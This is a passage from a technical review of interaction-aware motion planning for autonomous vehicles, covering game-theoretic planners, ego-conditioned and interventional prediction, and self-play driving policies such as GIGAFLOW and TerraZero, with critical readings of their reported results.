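Courtesy alone does not remove the worse equilibrium. If the ego vehicle plans to wait and the rear driver takes that plan as fixed, easing off raises the rear driver's cost by 1 unit and helps nobody. Even a very courteous driver therefore holds speed in an open-loop game. Putting weight on the other driver's cost changes the rear driver's choice only if the rear driver can expect the ego vehicle to use the gap, which a feedback game can allow.

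### Several guesses about the same driver

A planner rarely knows what another driver wants. *Multi-Hypothesis Interactions in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) handles this by putting several copies of the driver into the game, one for each hypothesis about what the driver wants. For a slow car in the next lane, one copy might change lanes and another might stay in its lane.

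They make each copy responsible for avoiding the ego vehicle, then add the copies' costs to the ego vehicle's own. For one copy whose hypothesis has probability $p$, the ego vehicle minimises

$$L_{\text{ego}}+\frac{p}{1-p}\,L_{\text{copy}}.$$

Laine and colleagues call the added part a politeness term. If a lane change is 90 per cent likely, the weight is 9, and the ego vehicle slows down to lower that copy's cost. At 10 per cent, the weight is about 0.11, and the ego vehicle drives past at nearly its normal speed. The method needs a feedback game because in an open-loop game the copy's trajectory would be fixed, so the ego vehicle could not lower the copy's cost and the politeness term would have no effect.

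The weights make it easy to adjust how assertive the car is, but they are a doubtful way to manage risk. A lane change that happens one time in ten is hardly rare, yet the planner then relies on the other driver to do most of the work of avoiding a crash. Laine and colleagues themselves warn that relying on others to avoid a collision can be dangerous if they don't.

In one of Laine and colleagues' simulations, hypotheses about two other cars conflicted. The ego vehicle was trying to change lanes, and its planner treated it as nearly certain that a fast car was coming up behind and that another car would move into the same lane. It would have had to speed up to be polite to the first car and slow down to be polite to the second, so the planner chose a speed in between. Laine and colleagues recommend giving the other car that is changing lanes a higher weight in such cases, though the weights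 would then no longer be probabilities. Their prototype took between 2 and 31 seconds per solution, but they expect that an efficient version could run in half a second.

Contingency games extend contingency planning by letting the other agents respond to the ego vehicle in each branch. Schweppe and Schmuck (2025), in *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction*, combine such a game with a higher layer that tracks long-term tasks, such as always returning to the right-hand lane. The lower layer estimates how likely each of the other agents' possible intentions is and blends the matching ego trajectories into the next steering and speed command. Schweppe and Schmuck report that existing solvers were too slow for this and that ALGAMES can have trouble converging when the constraints are complex, so they wrote their own approximate solver.

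### An equilibrium planner on a test track

Researchers have tested most of these methods only on simulated cars or small robots. Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, tested theirs in an automated Renault Zoé, which met a human driver at a junction without traffic lights on a closed track near Versailles.

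For any pair of trajectories, one for each driver, the planner estimates how much each driver could gain by switching to another trajectory while the other driver's stays the same, and adds the two gains together. At an equilibrium, the sum is zero. The planner searches for such a pair using particle swarm optimisation. This method moves many candidate pairs through the space of possibilities, steering each towards the best position on its own path so far and the best found by the whole swarm. With up to 160 possible strategies per driver, the search took less than 50 milliseconds on average.

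A sum of zero does not prove that the trajectories form an equilibrium, because the planner compares each trajectory with only a random sample of options and may have missed a better alternative. Every equilibrium has a sum of zero, so the sum does not help the planner choose the one that the human driver has in mind.

The paper describes two encounters in which the Zoé and a human-driven car were turning left from opposite directions. In the first, the Zoé slowed to about 2 m/s, let the other car clear the shared area and then crossed without stopping. In the second, the other car was still far away, and the Zoé went first. These encounters show that the planner can run on a real car. But a planner with a reasonable fixed forecast might well have driven the same way both times, and Naidja and colleagues did not compare the two.

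Some planners compute an equilibrium but still treat other drivers as partly passive. *Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory* (Panahandeh, Pirani and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that lets each road user choose among a few directions at every step and checks every combination of choices for a Nash equilibrium. The planner assumes that everyone except the automated vehicle keeps a constant speed over the planning horizon, so it can predict that another driver will swerve to make room but not that the driver will brake. Panahandeh and colleagues also note that a step may have no equilibrium among the choices the planner checks.

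### Do people drive as these models predict?

An equilibrium is a useful forecast only if people drive roughly as it predicts. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) tested this on drone footage of 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians at a busy junction in Waterloo, Canada. The study set up a new game every second for each turning vehicle, covering the next five seconds. In each game, drivers first chose a manoeuvre, such as waiting or turning, and then a trajectory to carry it out.

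Sarkar and Czarnecki compared 25 models of how drivers choose manoeuvres. In some, drivers ignore other people's goals and either hope for the best case or guard against the worst. In others, some drivers respond to people who think this way. The rest assume that drivers play a Nash equilibrium with occasional errors. In these models, the probability of a manoeuvre falls exponentially as it gets worse for the driver, as in Fisac and colleagues' model of the human driver, but here the manoeuvre is compared with the equilibrium choice.

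The Nash models with errors fitted the recorded manoeuvres best, provided they included several trajectories for each manoeuvre, including the most extreme ones. A version that included only one typical trajectory per manoeuvre predicted new data worse than any of the other 24 models. Sarkar and Czarnecki conclude that a planner without the computing power to consider several trajectories per manoeuvre should use a simpler model of behaviour.

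Accuracy varied more between situations than between models, and no model was best everywhere. Drivers in the middle of a right turn, for example, stayed much closer to the models' predictions than drivers preparing to turn left. Sarkar and Czarnecki set the weights on progress, distance from other vehicles and respect for pedestrians by hand, so a driver who seems to have made an error may have had different priorities.

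In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated such priorities from recordings of four intersections in Washington, D.C. For each of 819 vehicles, they fitted ten parameters, including the driver's preferred speed and the weight on keeping a gap. They solved the game with a version of iLQGames. The fitted trajectories were on average 1.00 metre from the real ones.

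This close fit is weak evidence that drivers play a game. Khakpour and colleagues also fitted a version in which each vehicle plans against fixed forecasts of the others, which is passive treatment, and a cooperative version in which all vehicles minimise their total cost. These came within 1.03 and 1.05 metres, respectively. With ten parameters per vehicle, all three versions could reproduce the motion they had been fitted to.

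As a stricter test, Khakpour and colleagues predicted the motion of new vehicles from the starting state alone, giving each vehicle the average parameters of similar drivers. They compared the three versions with SUMO, a widely used rule-based traffic simulator, and with a model that learns one reward for all drivers and assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity. The table shows the average position error in metres. In the last column, each of the 819 vehicles received parameters estimated without data from its own group of recordings.

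| Model | 96 new vehicles, end point given | 96 new vehicles, only route given | 819 vehicles, only route given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash game | 4.33 | 7.42 | 7.45 |
| Fixed forecasts | 4.41 | 7.79 | 7.78 |
| Cooperative | 4.09 | 7.91 | 7.77 |
| One learned reward | 4.16 | 8.03 | 8.38 |
| SUMO | 4.10 | 11.69 | 11.06 |

When the models were given each vehicle's final position, none had a significantly smaller position error than the others. When they were given only the route, the Nash game was the most accurate. Among the 819 vehicles, its error was 0.47 metres smaller than that of the version with fixed forecasts for vehicles that had another vehicle nearby to interact with, but only 0.07 metres smaller for the rest. This supports Khakpour and colleagues' view that drivers anticipate one another while pursuing their own goals.

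The advantage is still small, at about 6 per cent of the error for interacting vehicles. The passive version also used crude forecasts, in which each vehicle drove to its destination as if no others were there, so a good learned forecast might close the gap. Most of the remaining error probably has nothing to do with strategy. In the Nash game, about 90 per cent of the squared error was along the vehicle's path, so the model mostly got the timing wrong, partly because the recordings did not include the traffic lights.

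The recordings also contained few close encounters between vehicles on crossing paths, so Khakpour and colleagues could not estimate how much weight drivers give to avoiding a conflict. To see what this weight does, they created 93 much closer encounters by shifting one vehicle in recorded pairs so that both would reach the same point within two seconds of each other. The game controlled both vehicles.

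With the weight at 100, roughly the fitted value for vehicles driving straight on, the two collided in 43 per cent of the encounters. Raising it to 1,000 cut this to 12 per cent. There were no collisions once Khakpour and colleagues also raised the weight on smooth steering and made the penalty for near-contact much stiffer. They chose these settings to meet safety and comfort targets, so the result shows that the game can avoid crashes in tight encounters, but not that people would drive the same way.

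## How can a forecast be made to depend on the vehicle's own plan?

Ego-conditioned prediction learns other drivers' responses from recorded traffic, whereas game-theoretic planners derive them from assumptions about what those drivers want. A neural network takes a candidate plan $X$ for the ego vehicle as an extra input, so it estimates $p(Y\mid H,X)$ instead of $p(Y\mid H)$.

*Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) uses an early, simpler version. It forecasts what one neighbouring driver would do if the ego vehicle were absent, and attributes any change from that forecast to the ego vehicle. This is an approximation, because the driver may instead be braking for a car further ahead.

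*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) uses a learned model to measure how much one vehicle's future motion influences another driver. It forecasts the driver's behaviour with and without knowledge of that motion, then calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts. This measures how much the two probability distributions differ, and is zero if they are the same. If a driver yields 10 per cent of the time in general and 60 per cent of the time under a particular plan, the divergence is about 1.1 bits.

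### Motion as a sequence of tokens

Many recent predictors work like language models. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), developed at Waymo, uses movements as its "words". Every half second, the model picks one of 169 tokens for each road user. One token repeats the previous step's movement, and the others adjust that movement forwards, backwards or sideways. An eight-second forecast for two vehicles is therefore a sequence of 32 tokens.

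The model picks the tokens for one step independently of one another, but each depends on all the tokens from earlier steps:

$$p(A_1,\dots,A_T\mid H)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{n=1}^{N}p\bigl(a_t^n\mid A_{<t},H\bigr).$$

Here $a_t^n$ is the token for agent $n$ at step $t$, and $A_{<t}$ is all agents' earlier tokens. Choosing the tokens within a step independently is reasonable because drivers generally take at least half a second to lift their foot off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes.

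The planner makes the forecast depend on a candidate plan by replacing the token that the model would have picked for the ego vehicle at each step with the one that matches the plan. The model then generates everyone else's next tokens from a history that includes the plan so far. If the ego vehicle starts to edge over after two seconds, the rear driver's tokens can change from the next step onwards. The same network gives a different forecast for a different candidate plan, without retraining.

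Seff and colleagues give an example with a turning car and a pedestrian. The model's most likely forecast for the pedestrian alone is that the pedestrian crosses the road. When they fix the car's tokens to the turn, the most likely forecast is that the pedestrian waits.

### Which comes first, the plan or the forecast?

Conditioning the forecast on the plan creates a circular problem, because the planner needs a forecast to choose a plan and a plan to compute the forecast. An optimiser that improves one plan in small steps would have to rerun the forecasting network after every step and calculate how the forecast changes. Börve (2026), in *Towards Safe and Efficient, Interactive Planning with Learning-based Optimal Control*, warns that this can be too slow for real-time driving when the network is large. Planners usually avoid the problem by comparing many candidate plans, because the network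 can compute a forecast for each candidate before the planner chooses one.

Mustafa and colleagues do this with a sampling method called model predictive path integral control. The planner takes the plan from the last cycle and makes many random variations of it. It computes forecasts for these variations, gives each variation $U^{(i)}$ a cost $S^{(i)}$, and blends them into a new plan:

$$U^*=\sum_i w_i\,U^{(i)},\qquad w_i\propto e^{-S^{(i)}/\beta}.$$

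A variation whose cost is $\beta$ higher than another's gets only 37 per cent of the other's weight. As described earlier, the average of two safe plans may be unsafe, though a small $\beta$ gives the lowest-cost plans most of the weight in the blend.

Other drivers may respond to the same plan in several ways, so the number of forecasts grows quickly. A thousand variations of a plan with ten sampled responses each would require 10,000 forecasts per cycle. Mustafa and colleagues therefore group similar variations and compute forecasts for only one from each group, assuming that other drivers respond in much the same way to similar plans.

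Another option is tree search. Chen, Karkus and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models*, built two matching trees at NVIDIA. The trajectory tree contains candidate plans, divided into stages, and the scenario tree contains forecasts of how surrounding vehicles will move under each plan. Let $r$ be one segment of a plan, $e$ a forecast for that segment, and $L(r,e)$ the cost of driving it. The planner works backwards from the final stage to find the expected cost of everything that follows:

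$$V(r,e)=L(r,e)+\min_{r'}\ \sum_{e'}P(e'\mid e,r)\,V(r',e').$$

Here $r'$ is a segment that can follow $r$, and $e'$ is one of the forecasts for $r'$. The planner can choose $r'$ after observing how the other vehicles responded in the current stage, but before they respond in the next one.

In the earlier example of edging over, a scenario tree can set the probability that the rear driver makes room at 10 per cent on the branch where the ego vehicle stays put and 60 per cent on the branch where it edges over.

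The two trees must also satisfy a condition called causal consistency. If two plans are identical for the first three seconds, the forecasts for those three seconds must be identical too. Otherwise, a forecast might show a driver braking now for a merge that the ego vehicle makes four seconds later in only one of the plans.

Chen and colleagues tested the planner with three predictors in 100 simulated scenes, in which learned models drove the surrounding cars. With two of the predictors, conditioning reduced the share of time the ego vehicle spent in collision, from 0.53 to 0.46 per cent and from 1.30 to 0.97 per cent. With the third, it raised the share from 0.63 to 1.00 per cent. The ego vehicle travelled farther with conditioning for all three predictors, though only slightly farther for one. Conditioning also made prediction 4 to 67 times slower, although the code was not optimised for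 speed.

*DTPP* (Huang, Karkus and colleagues, 2023) removed most of that delay. Its network processes the road and everyone's recent motion once, then produces forecasts for all the candidate plans together. The planner considers up to 30 plans for the next three seconds, keeps the best five, and extends each in six ways to cover eight seconds. A planning cycle takes 98 milliseconds, compared with 91 when forecasts don't depend on the plan and 599 with a network that processes the scene again for every plan.

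DTPP's conditioned forecasts were slightly less accurate than unconditioned ones, with an average position error of 1.18 metres over eight seconds instead of 1.05, but the planner drove better with them. When surrounding vehicles could react to the vehicle being planned for, conditioning raised the planner's score from 0.841 to 0.898 on nuPlan's zero-to-one scale, which combines safety, efficiency and comfort.

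The score rose by the same amount, from 0.840 to 0.896, when the surrounding vehicles could not react, so the improvement in that test cannot have come from influencing other drivers. Conditioning may have helped in another way, such as by improving the cost function, which DTPP learns together with the predictor.

A planner can also keep ordinary forecasts and add rules about when another driver will react. *IR-STP* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) makes the ego vehicle avoid another car's predicted path up to a certain point, then assumes the other car will avoid the ego vehicle. In simulation, this reduced collisions by about 18 per cent when the planner had three forecasts for each vehicle. The approach avoids the circular problem of a forecast and a plan that each depend on the other, but engineers have to write the rules by hand.

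### Observing a merge and imposing one

Recordings show which plans and responses occurred together, but not which caused which. Suppose that in 40 of 100 recorded encounters, the rear driver was about to make room anyway, and the other driver noticed this and merged in 36 of them. In the remaining 60, the rear driver never yielded, and the other driver merged only 4 times. The rear driver therefore yielded in 36 of the 40 merges, so a model trained on these recordings predicts a 90 per cent chance of yielding when the ego vehicle merges.

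If an automated car merges without checking what the rear driver is doing, and the merge itself has no effect on that driver, the chance of yielding is only 40 per cent. The model treats merging as a cause of yielding, but in the recordings people merged because the other driver was already making room.

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, distinguish between observing a plan and imposing it. The observational forecast $p(Y\mid H,X)$ describes what others did when a human ego driver chose to follow plan $X$. The interventional forecast $p(Y\mid H,\mathrm{do}(X))$ describes what they would do if the ego vehicle followed $X$ regardless of their behaviour. A planner that compares candidate plans needs the interventional forecast.

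If drivers respond only to what has already happened, and $H$ includes everything else that influences them, the two forecasts are related as follows:

$$p(Y\mid H,X)=p(Y\mid H,\mathrm{do}(X))\times\frac{\prod_k p(X_k\mid X_{<k},Y_{<k},H)}{p(X\mid H)}.$$

The numerator is the probability that a human ego driver would have followed $X$ while the others did $Y$. People rarely merge into a gap that is closing, so this probability is tiny for futures in which the rear driver refuses to yield. The observational forecast therefore gives very little weight to the futures in which an aggressive merge would cause a crash.

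Tang and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths crossed. The "human" car was travelling at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s. The robot's plan was to accelerate hard to 10 m/s and cross first. In the observational forecast, the human car always yielded and the cars never collided. When the robot carried out the plan, the human car sometimes did not yield, and when it did, it began braking much later than forecast.

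A network that receives the whole plan at once can learn the observational forecast, because it can use the ego vehicle's later moves to infer what others did earlier. Token overwriting prevents this, since each token depends only on earlier ones. To measure the difference, Seff and colleagues gave one version of their model a vehicle's complete future in advance. This improved the accuracy score for the other road user by 8.2 per cent over an unconditioned forecast, compared with 3.7 per cent for step-by-step conditioning.

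They warn that most of the additional improvement comes from predictions that make no sense as reactions. For example, suppose the ego vehicle is waiting behind a stationary car, and the planner considers driving forward. In recordings, the car behind usually moves only after the one in front has moved, so a model that receives the whole plan may forecast that the car in front will drive off. If the ego vehicle followed the plan, it would hit that car.

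The more dangerous model therefore scores higher on accuracy when tested on recordings. Tang and colleagues devised a separate test. They split the ego plan into three two-second parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast for the first two seconds. The later parts should not help, because other drivers cannot respond to moves that have not happened yet. In Trajectron++, a predictor that accepts ego plans, each later part improved the forecast about a third as much as the first.

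When Tang and colleagues blocked the connection responsible, the later parts' contributions fell to almost zero. The improvement over the model without conditioning, on one measure of accuracy, also fell from 13.4 per cent to 4.8 per cent. A benchmark based only on this measure would have ranked the flawed model higher.

Blocking the connection does not remove the influence of causes missing from the recordings. A driver may have merged because the rear driver flashed their headlights, and if the sensors missed the signal, the model will still attribute the rear driver's yielding to the merge. Seff and colleagues give such hidden causes as one reason they do not claim to model causal relationships. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) similarly warns that, for simulated models in general, conditioning on an action does not by itself identify how the world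 would respond to an action that nobody chose.

Chen and colleagues trained their tree planner's predictors on plans that nobody drove by slightly altering the ego vehicle's recorded path. They kept the other drivers' recorded motion as the correct answer, but penalised forecasts that collided with the altered path. This penalty trains the network to predict that other drivers will stay out of the ego vehicle's way. Trautman and Krause feared that a similar assumption would make robots overaggressive.

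Simulators can show how other vehicles respond when a planner carries out its plans. In *Learning Interaction-aware Motion Prediction Model for Decision-making in Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated car explores traffic while its predictor learns from how others react. At first the car ignores its planner's safety penalty and heads for its goal, then it does so less and less often. During these periods it does not wait for others to yield, so their reactions are better evidence of the effects of its moves. The exploration improved the success rate in later tests, but no company could let a car learn this way on public roads, and simulated drivers may not respond as people do.

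Even a predictor trained on imposed plans may be wrong about plans unlike those in its training data. A planner that searches for the best-scoring plan can then choose an unfamiliar one because the forecast for it is too optimistic. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend adding a program that detects unfamiliar plans.

### One predictor and five planners

To find out what conditioning contributes, researchers need to compare planners that are otherwise the same. Mustafa and colleagues did this in August 2026 by testing their method against four baselines with the same predictor and the same sampling planner. The predictor was a small version of SMART, which generates motion token by token. The five planners used it in different ways:

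- The full method computes several possible responses to the sampled ego plans, and lets the probability of each response change as the plan unfolds.
- The predict-then-plan baseline computes several forecasts that do not depend on the ego plan.
- The previous-plan baseline conditions its forecasts only on the plan chosen in the last cycle, so it cannot compare responses to alternatives.
- The single-response baseline conditions on each sampled plan but considers only the most likely response from each driver.
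- The fixed-probability baseline considers several responses to each plan, but their probabilities stay the same over the planning horizon.

The full method can probe other drivers without the information bonus that Sadigh used. If a driver might yield or carry on, the planner has to allow for both, which raises the estimated risk of a collision. A plan that makes the driver's response clear early reduces this risk, so the planner tends to favour it.

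The tests used three situations in the nuPlan simulator. A formula controlled the surrounding cars, and the researchers varied how cooperative those cars were. In the left-turn test, a deadlock means the ego vehicle failed to resolve the encounter and got stuck.

| Planner | Adjacent-lane merges completed | On-ramp collisions | Left-turn collisions | Left-turn deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
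| Predict-then-plan | 37.5% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Previous plan | 56.25% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Single response | 62.5% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Fixed probabilities | 56.25% | 15% | 10% | 30% |

The full method completed twice as many adjacent-lane merges as predict-then-plan and took 11.8 seconds on average, compared with 13.0. On the ramp, it merged in 8.3 seconds without collisions, while predict-then-plan took 11.5 seconds and collided in 10 per cent of runs.

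The simpler conditioned planners also merged faster than predict-then-plan on the ramp, in 7.5 to 9.1 seconds, but they collided more often. Mustafa and colleagues attribute the extra collisions to forecasts that overestimated the other driver's cooperation. Ullrich and colleagues also describe conditioned forecasts as leading to more aggressive driving than unconditioned ones. A planner that conditions its forecasts on its own plan but allows for too few responses may therefore be more dangerous than one that does not condition them at all.

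The samples are too small to measure these differences precisely. The paper reports 20 runs for each situation, but 20 runs could not produce its merge percentages. The percentages match 16 runs per planner, with 12 successes for the full method and 6 for predict-then-plan. If the planners were equally good and the runs independent, a difference at least that large would occur about 7 per cent of the time. Zero collisions in 20 runs is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14 per cent.

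The full method had the best merge rate and the lowest collision and deadlock rates, so chance is less likely to explain all the results. However, Mustafa and colleagues ran the tests only with simulated drivers, and they chose how willing those drivers were to yield. The results show that the way a planner uses a conditioned forecast matters, but they don't measure how often human drivers would yield to the vehicle.

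### What robotaxi and truck developers have disclosed

Waymo uses one decoder both to predict other road users' behaviour and to generate the vehicle's trajectories. Vanhoucke's Waymo presentation, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, uses MotionLM to illustrate "driving as a conversation" and contrasts separate forecasts with a causal joint "dialogue". The slides also report that performance improves with larger models, more data and more computation at run time.

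In *ML at Waymo*, Tsui (2026) shows this "generative world decoder" as part of Waymo's foundation model. According to Waymo, it also produces detailed maps and signals for validating the vehicle's trajectory.

A joint model can generate one likely scene in which everyone's movements, including the ego vehicle's, fit together. It can also predict how other drivers would respond to each of several candidate plans for the ego vehicle, and compare those responses. Only the second design uses ego-conditioned prediction to choose a plan. Both output driving actions and predictions, so the outputs alone are not enough to tell whether the software compares responses to different plans.

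Waymo (2026) has also introduced the Waymo World Model, a generative simulator that produces realistic camera and lidar data. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, engineers can change the car's actions to test whether it could have handled a situation differently. If the change would have affected other drivers, the simulator has to predict responses that nobody recorded. The difference between observing a plan and imposing it therefore matters here too.

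The evidence for trucks comes from research rather than a description of a commercial system. Börve, a doctoral student working at Volvo Group, studies planning for heavy vehicle combinations. In the thesis, Börve calls the separation of prediction from planning a "key flaw" in a common software design, and describes planners as "fully interactive" when the plan and the forecast influence each other.

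Börve tested fully interactive planners in simulation, using several ways of handling uncertainty about other drivers. The work has led to patent applications for controlling an autonomous vehicle in multi-lane traffic and for assisting with lane changes and overtaking. The applications show that the researchers see practical uses for the methods, but not that any truck on the road uses them.

Combining prediction and planning also makes a system somewhat harder to test than one with separate modules. Ullrich and colleagues warn that when prediction and planning depend on each other, the loop as a whole may produce unwanted behaviour even if every value passed between them is within its permitted range.

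## Can driving policies learn to interact by driving against copies of themselves?

Recordings of traffic rarely show how drivers would respond to a maneuver that nobody made. Self-play produces those responses in simulation, where one neural network, called a policy, drives every vehicle and learns by trial and error. When one copy edges into a lane, another brakes or holds its speed, and the policy learns from the result either way. Researchers therefore don't need a separate model of how other drivers respond.

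### The training loop

At each step, vehicle $i$ receives an observation $o_t^i$, such as the shape of the road and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. The policy $\pi_\theta$ turns this into probabilities for the available actions and picks one. *CounterPlay* (2026), which describes a way to improve finished self-play policies, treats the traffic as a game. In roughly its notation, training looks for parameters $\theta$ that give each vehicle a high total reward:

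$$a_t^i\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o_t^i,w^i),\qquad \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\,r^i(s_t,a_t^1,\dots,a_t^n;\,w^i)\Bigr].$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the traffic, $a_t^1$ to $a_t^n$ are the actions of all $n$ vehicles, and $w^i$ is a list of weights that sets what vehicle $i$ is rewarded for. The discount $\gamma$, slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less.

A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. If an action leads to more reward than estimated, training makes that action more likely in similar situations. All the vehicles share the same policy parameters, so the traffic improves along with the policy. The vehicles then drive with the updated policy, and the process repeats.

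Each self-play update improves a vehicle's actions against the other drivers' current behaviour. Käfer and colleagues' cars similarly replan against one another's current plans, but they treat those plans as fixed trajectories, whereas drivers in self-play react. Self-play is not generally guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium.

Self-play also avoids confusing what follows a merge with what the merge causes. Because the policy picks actions partly at random, it sometimes merges when the driver behind has given no sign of making room. These cases show the effect of the merge itself, though only among simulated drivers.

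### GIGAFLOW

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) scaled up self-play at Apple in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run uses no human driving data and covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days on eight graphics processors.

The reward has nine terms:

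| Term | What it does |
|---|---|
| Goal | Rewards reaching each waypoint and the destination |
| Collision | Penalises crashes, more heavily at higher speed |
| Off-road | Penalises leaving the road |
| Comfort | Penalises harsh or abruptly changing acceleration |
| Lane | Rewards driving along the lane and near its centre |
| Velocity | Rewards moving forward |
| Reverse | Penalises driving backwards |
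| Stop line | Penalises crossing the line at a red light |
| Time step | Charges a tiny amount for each moment, except while the vehicle is stationary |

The simulator draws most of the reward weights at random for each vehicle, which creates different types of driver. Reaching a waypoint earns 1 point, and a collision at speed $v$ subtracts $\alpha+0.1v$ points, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 3. In a crash at 10 m/s, the most careful driver therefore loses 4 points, while the least careful loses only 1, the same amount it earns at one waypoint. Some simulated drivers run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic.

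The policy receives the weights of the vehicle it is driving but not those of the others, so it must cope with drivers whose priorities it cannot observe. The simulator also occasionally hides other vehicles from up to 5 per cent of drivers, and it makes up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted a policy that stays safe without relying on others to cooperate.

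The policy gradually learned to negotiate. In one test, copies of it drove all the cars on a motorway where an obstruction forced several lanes into one. After a hundred million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After five billion, cars began to merge across lanes, though those on the far left usually failed. After a hundred billion, every car got through reliably. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also observed zipper merges, in which cars from two lanes take turns. In a test with a scripted oncoming car, the policy turned left if that car yielded and waited if it didn't.

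The policy beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks without training on any of them. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan, against 92.2 for the previous best planner. The scenes in nuPlan and in Waymo's simulator, Waymax, started from recordings, but a formula then controlled how the other cars sped up and braked. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' description of these tests as taking place "amidst human drivers" is therefore misleading.

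In a separate test, the policy averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents. All the other cars were copies of the policy, set to drive safely, so the figure is weak evidence of how safely it would drive among human drivers.

### TerraZero and other recent work

Copies of one policy can get stuck like the identical cars at the narrow passage. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) describe the risk as "degenerate, perfectly symmetric equilibria". Their system, built at the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition, varies each vehicle's reward weights and handling, and adds road users that follow hand-written rules. Some of the rule-based cars switch between cautious and assertive driving during a run. Others have already crashed and block the road, and pedestrians step into the road away from crossings.

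TerraZero takes its maps from real cities but places the vehicles at random, and it uses no recorded driving. The trained policy scored 94.19 on nuPlan's standard test. A version trained only on maps of American cities still drove on the left in Singapore, evidently because it follows the lane directions on the map. Its realism score there was 0.747, compared with 0.748 for a version whose training included Singapore. Wu and colleagues have not yet tested the policy on a physical vehicle, and in simulation it receives exact positions instead of camera images.

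Other researchers are working on that last limitation. *TerraTransfer* (2026) uses a self-play policy to teach an end-to-end policy, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) runs self-play directly on simulated camera views. PlusAI says in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that it trains its automated trucks this way.

GIGAFLOW's results are not easy to reproduce. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to deploy them. On one set of routes in the driving simulator CARLA, their better policy scored 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. Their networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and trained on far less driving, at most 630 simulated years.

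Some failures came from the reward, which penalised crossing a stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy sometimes drove round it on the wrong side of the road. Others were failures to negotiate. When the policy pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car controlled by CARLA rather than by a copy of the policy, both braked in time, but neither then made room for the other.

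Training against copies may also matter less than the GIGAFLOW results suggest. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy trained alongside up to ten copies of itself with one trained only among recorded and rule-based traffic. Self-play gave no consistent advantage across six evaluations.

### Conventions that people don't share

Self-play works best in games such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss and a policy that plays well against itself also does well against unfamiliar opponents. Driving is different because road users also have to coordinate, and there are often several workable ways to do it. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that self-play can produce "effective but alien" conventions. A policy rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of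 the road.

Rewards and maps can rule out such obvious cases, but they rarely determine who goes first in a narrow street. Suppose the copies learn that the longer vehicle always goes first. They pass one another without trouble and have an excellent safety record in simulation. But a person in a small car who arrives first would expect to go first, and a van driven by the learned policy might not yield. More practice against copies would only reinforce the convention, because it always works between copies.

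In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested how well self-play policies cope with unfamiliar traffic. They picked 1,000 highly interactive scenes and changed what controlled the surrounding cars. A run scores zero if the planner causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, it scores up to 100 based on comfort and lane-keeping.

| Planner | Self-play traffic | Rule-based traffic | Replayed human drivers |
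|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 45.1 | 37.1 |
| PDM, a rule-based planner | 29.2 | 24.1 | 20.7 |
| IDM, a car-following formula | 20.6 | 15.1 | 12.2 |
| SMART, trained on human driving | 33.8 | 28.1 | 38.3 |

A self-play policy scored 38 per cent lower among replayed human drivers than in self-play traffic, and Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that such policies overfit to the drivers they trained with. Overfitting probably explains only part of the drop. The rule-based planners PDM and IDM lost 29 and 41 per cent without having trained with any other drivers, so self-play traffic may be easier to drive in. Replayed drivers also cannot brake for a car that pulls out in front of them. Among replayed humans, the self-play policy still scored well above both rule-based planners.

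### Keeping the policy close to human driving

One remedy is to penalise the policy during training for departing from human habits. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, a 2024 paper, tried this on a small scale, and Cornelisse and colleagues repeated it with far more simulated driving. They first trained a network to imitate a small sample of recorded driving. They then froze this network, called the anchor $\tau$, and trained a new policy by self-play with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

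$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

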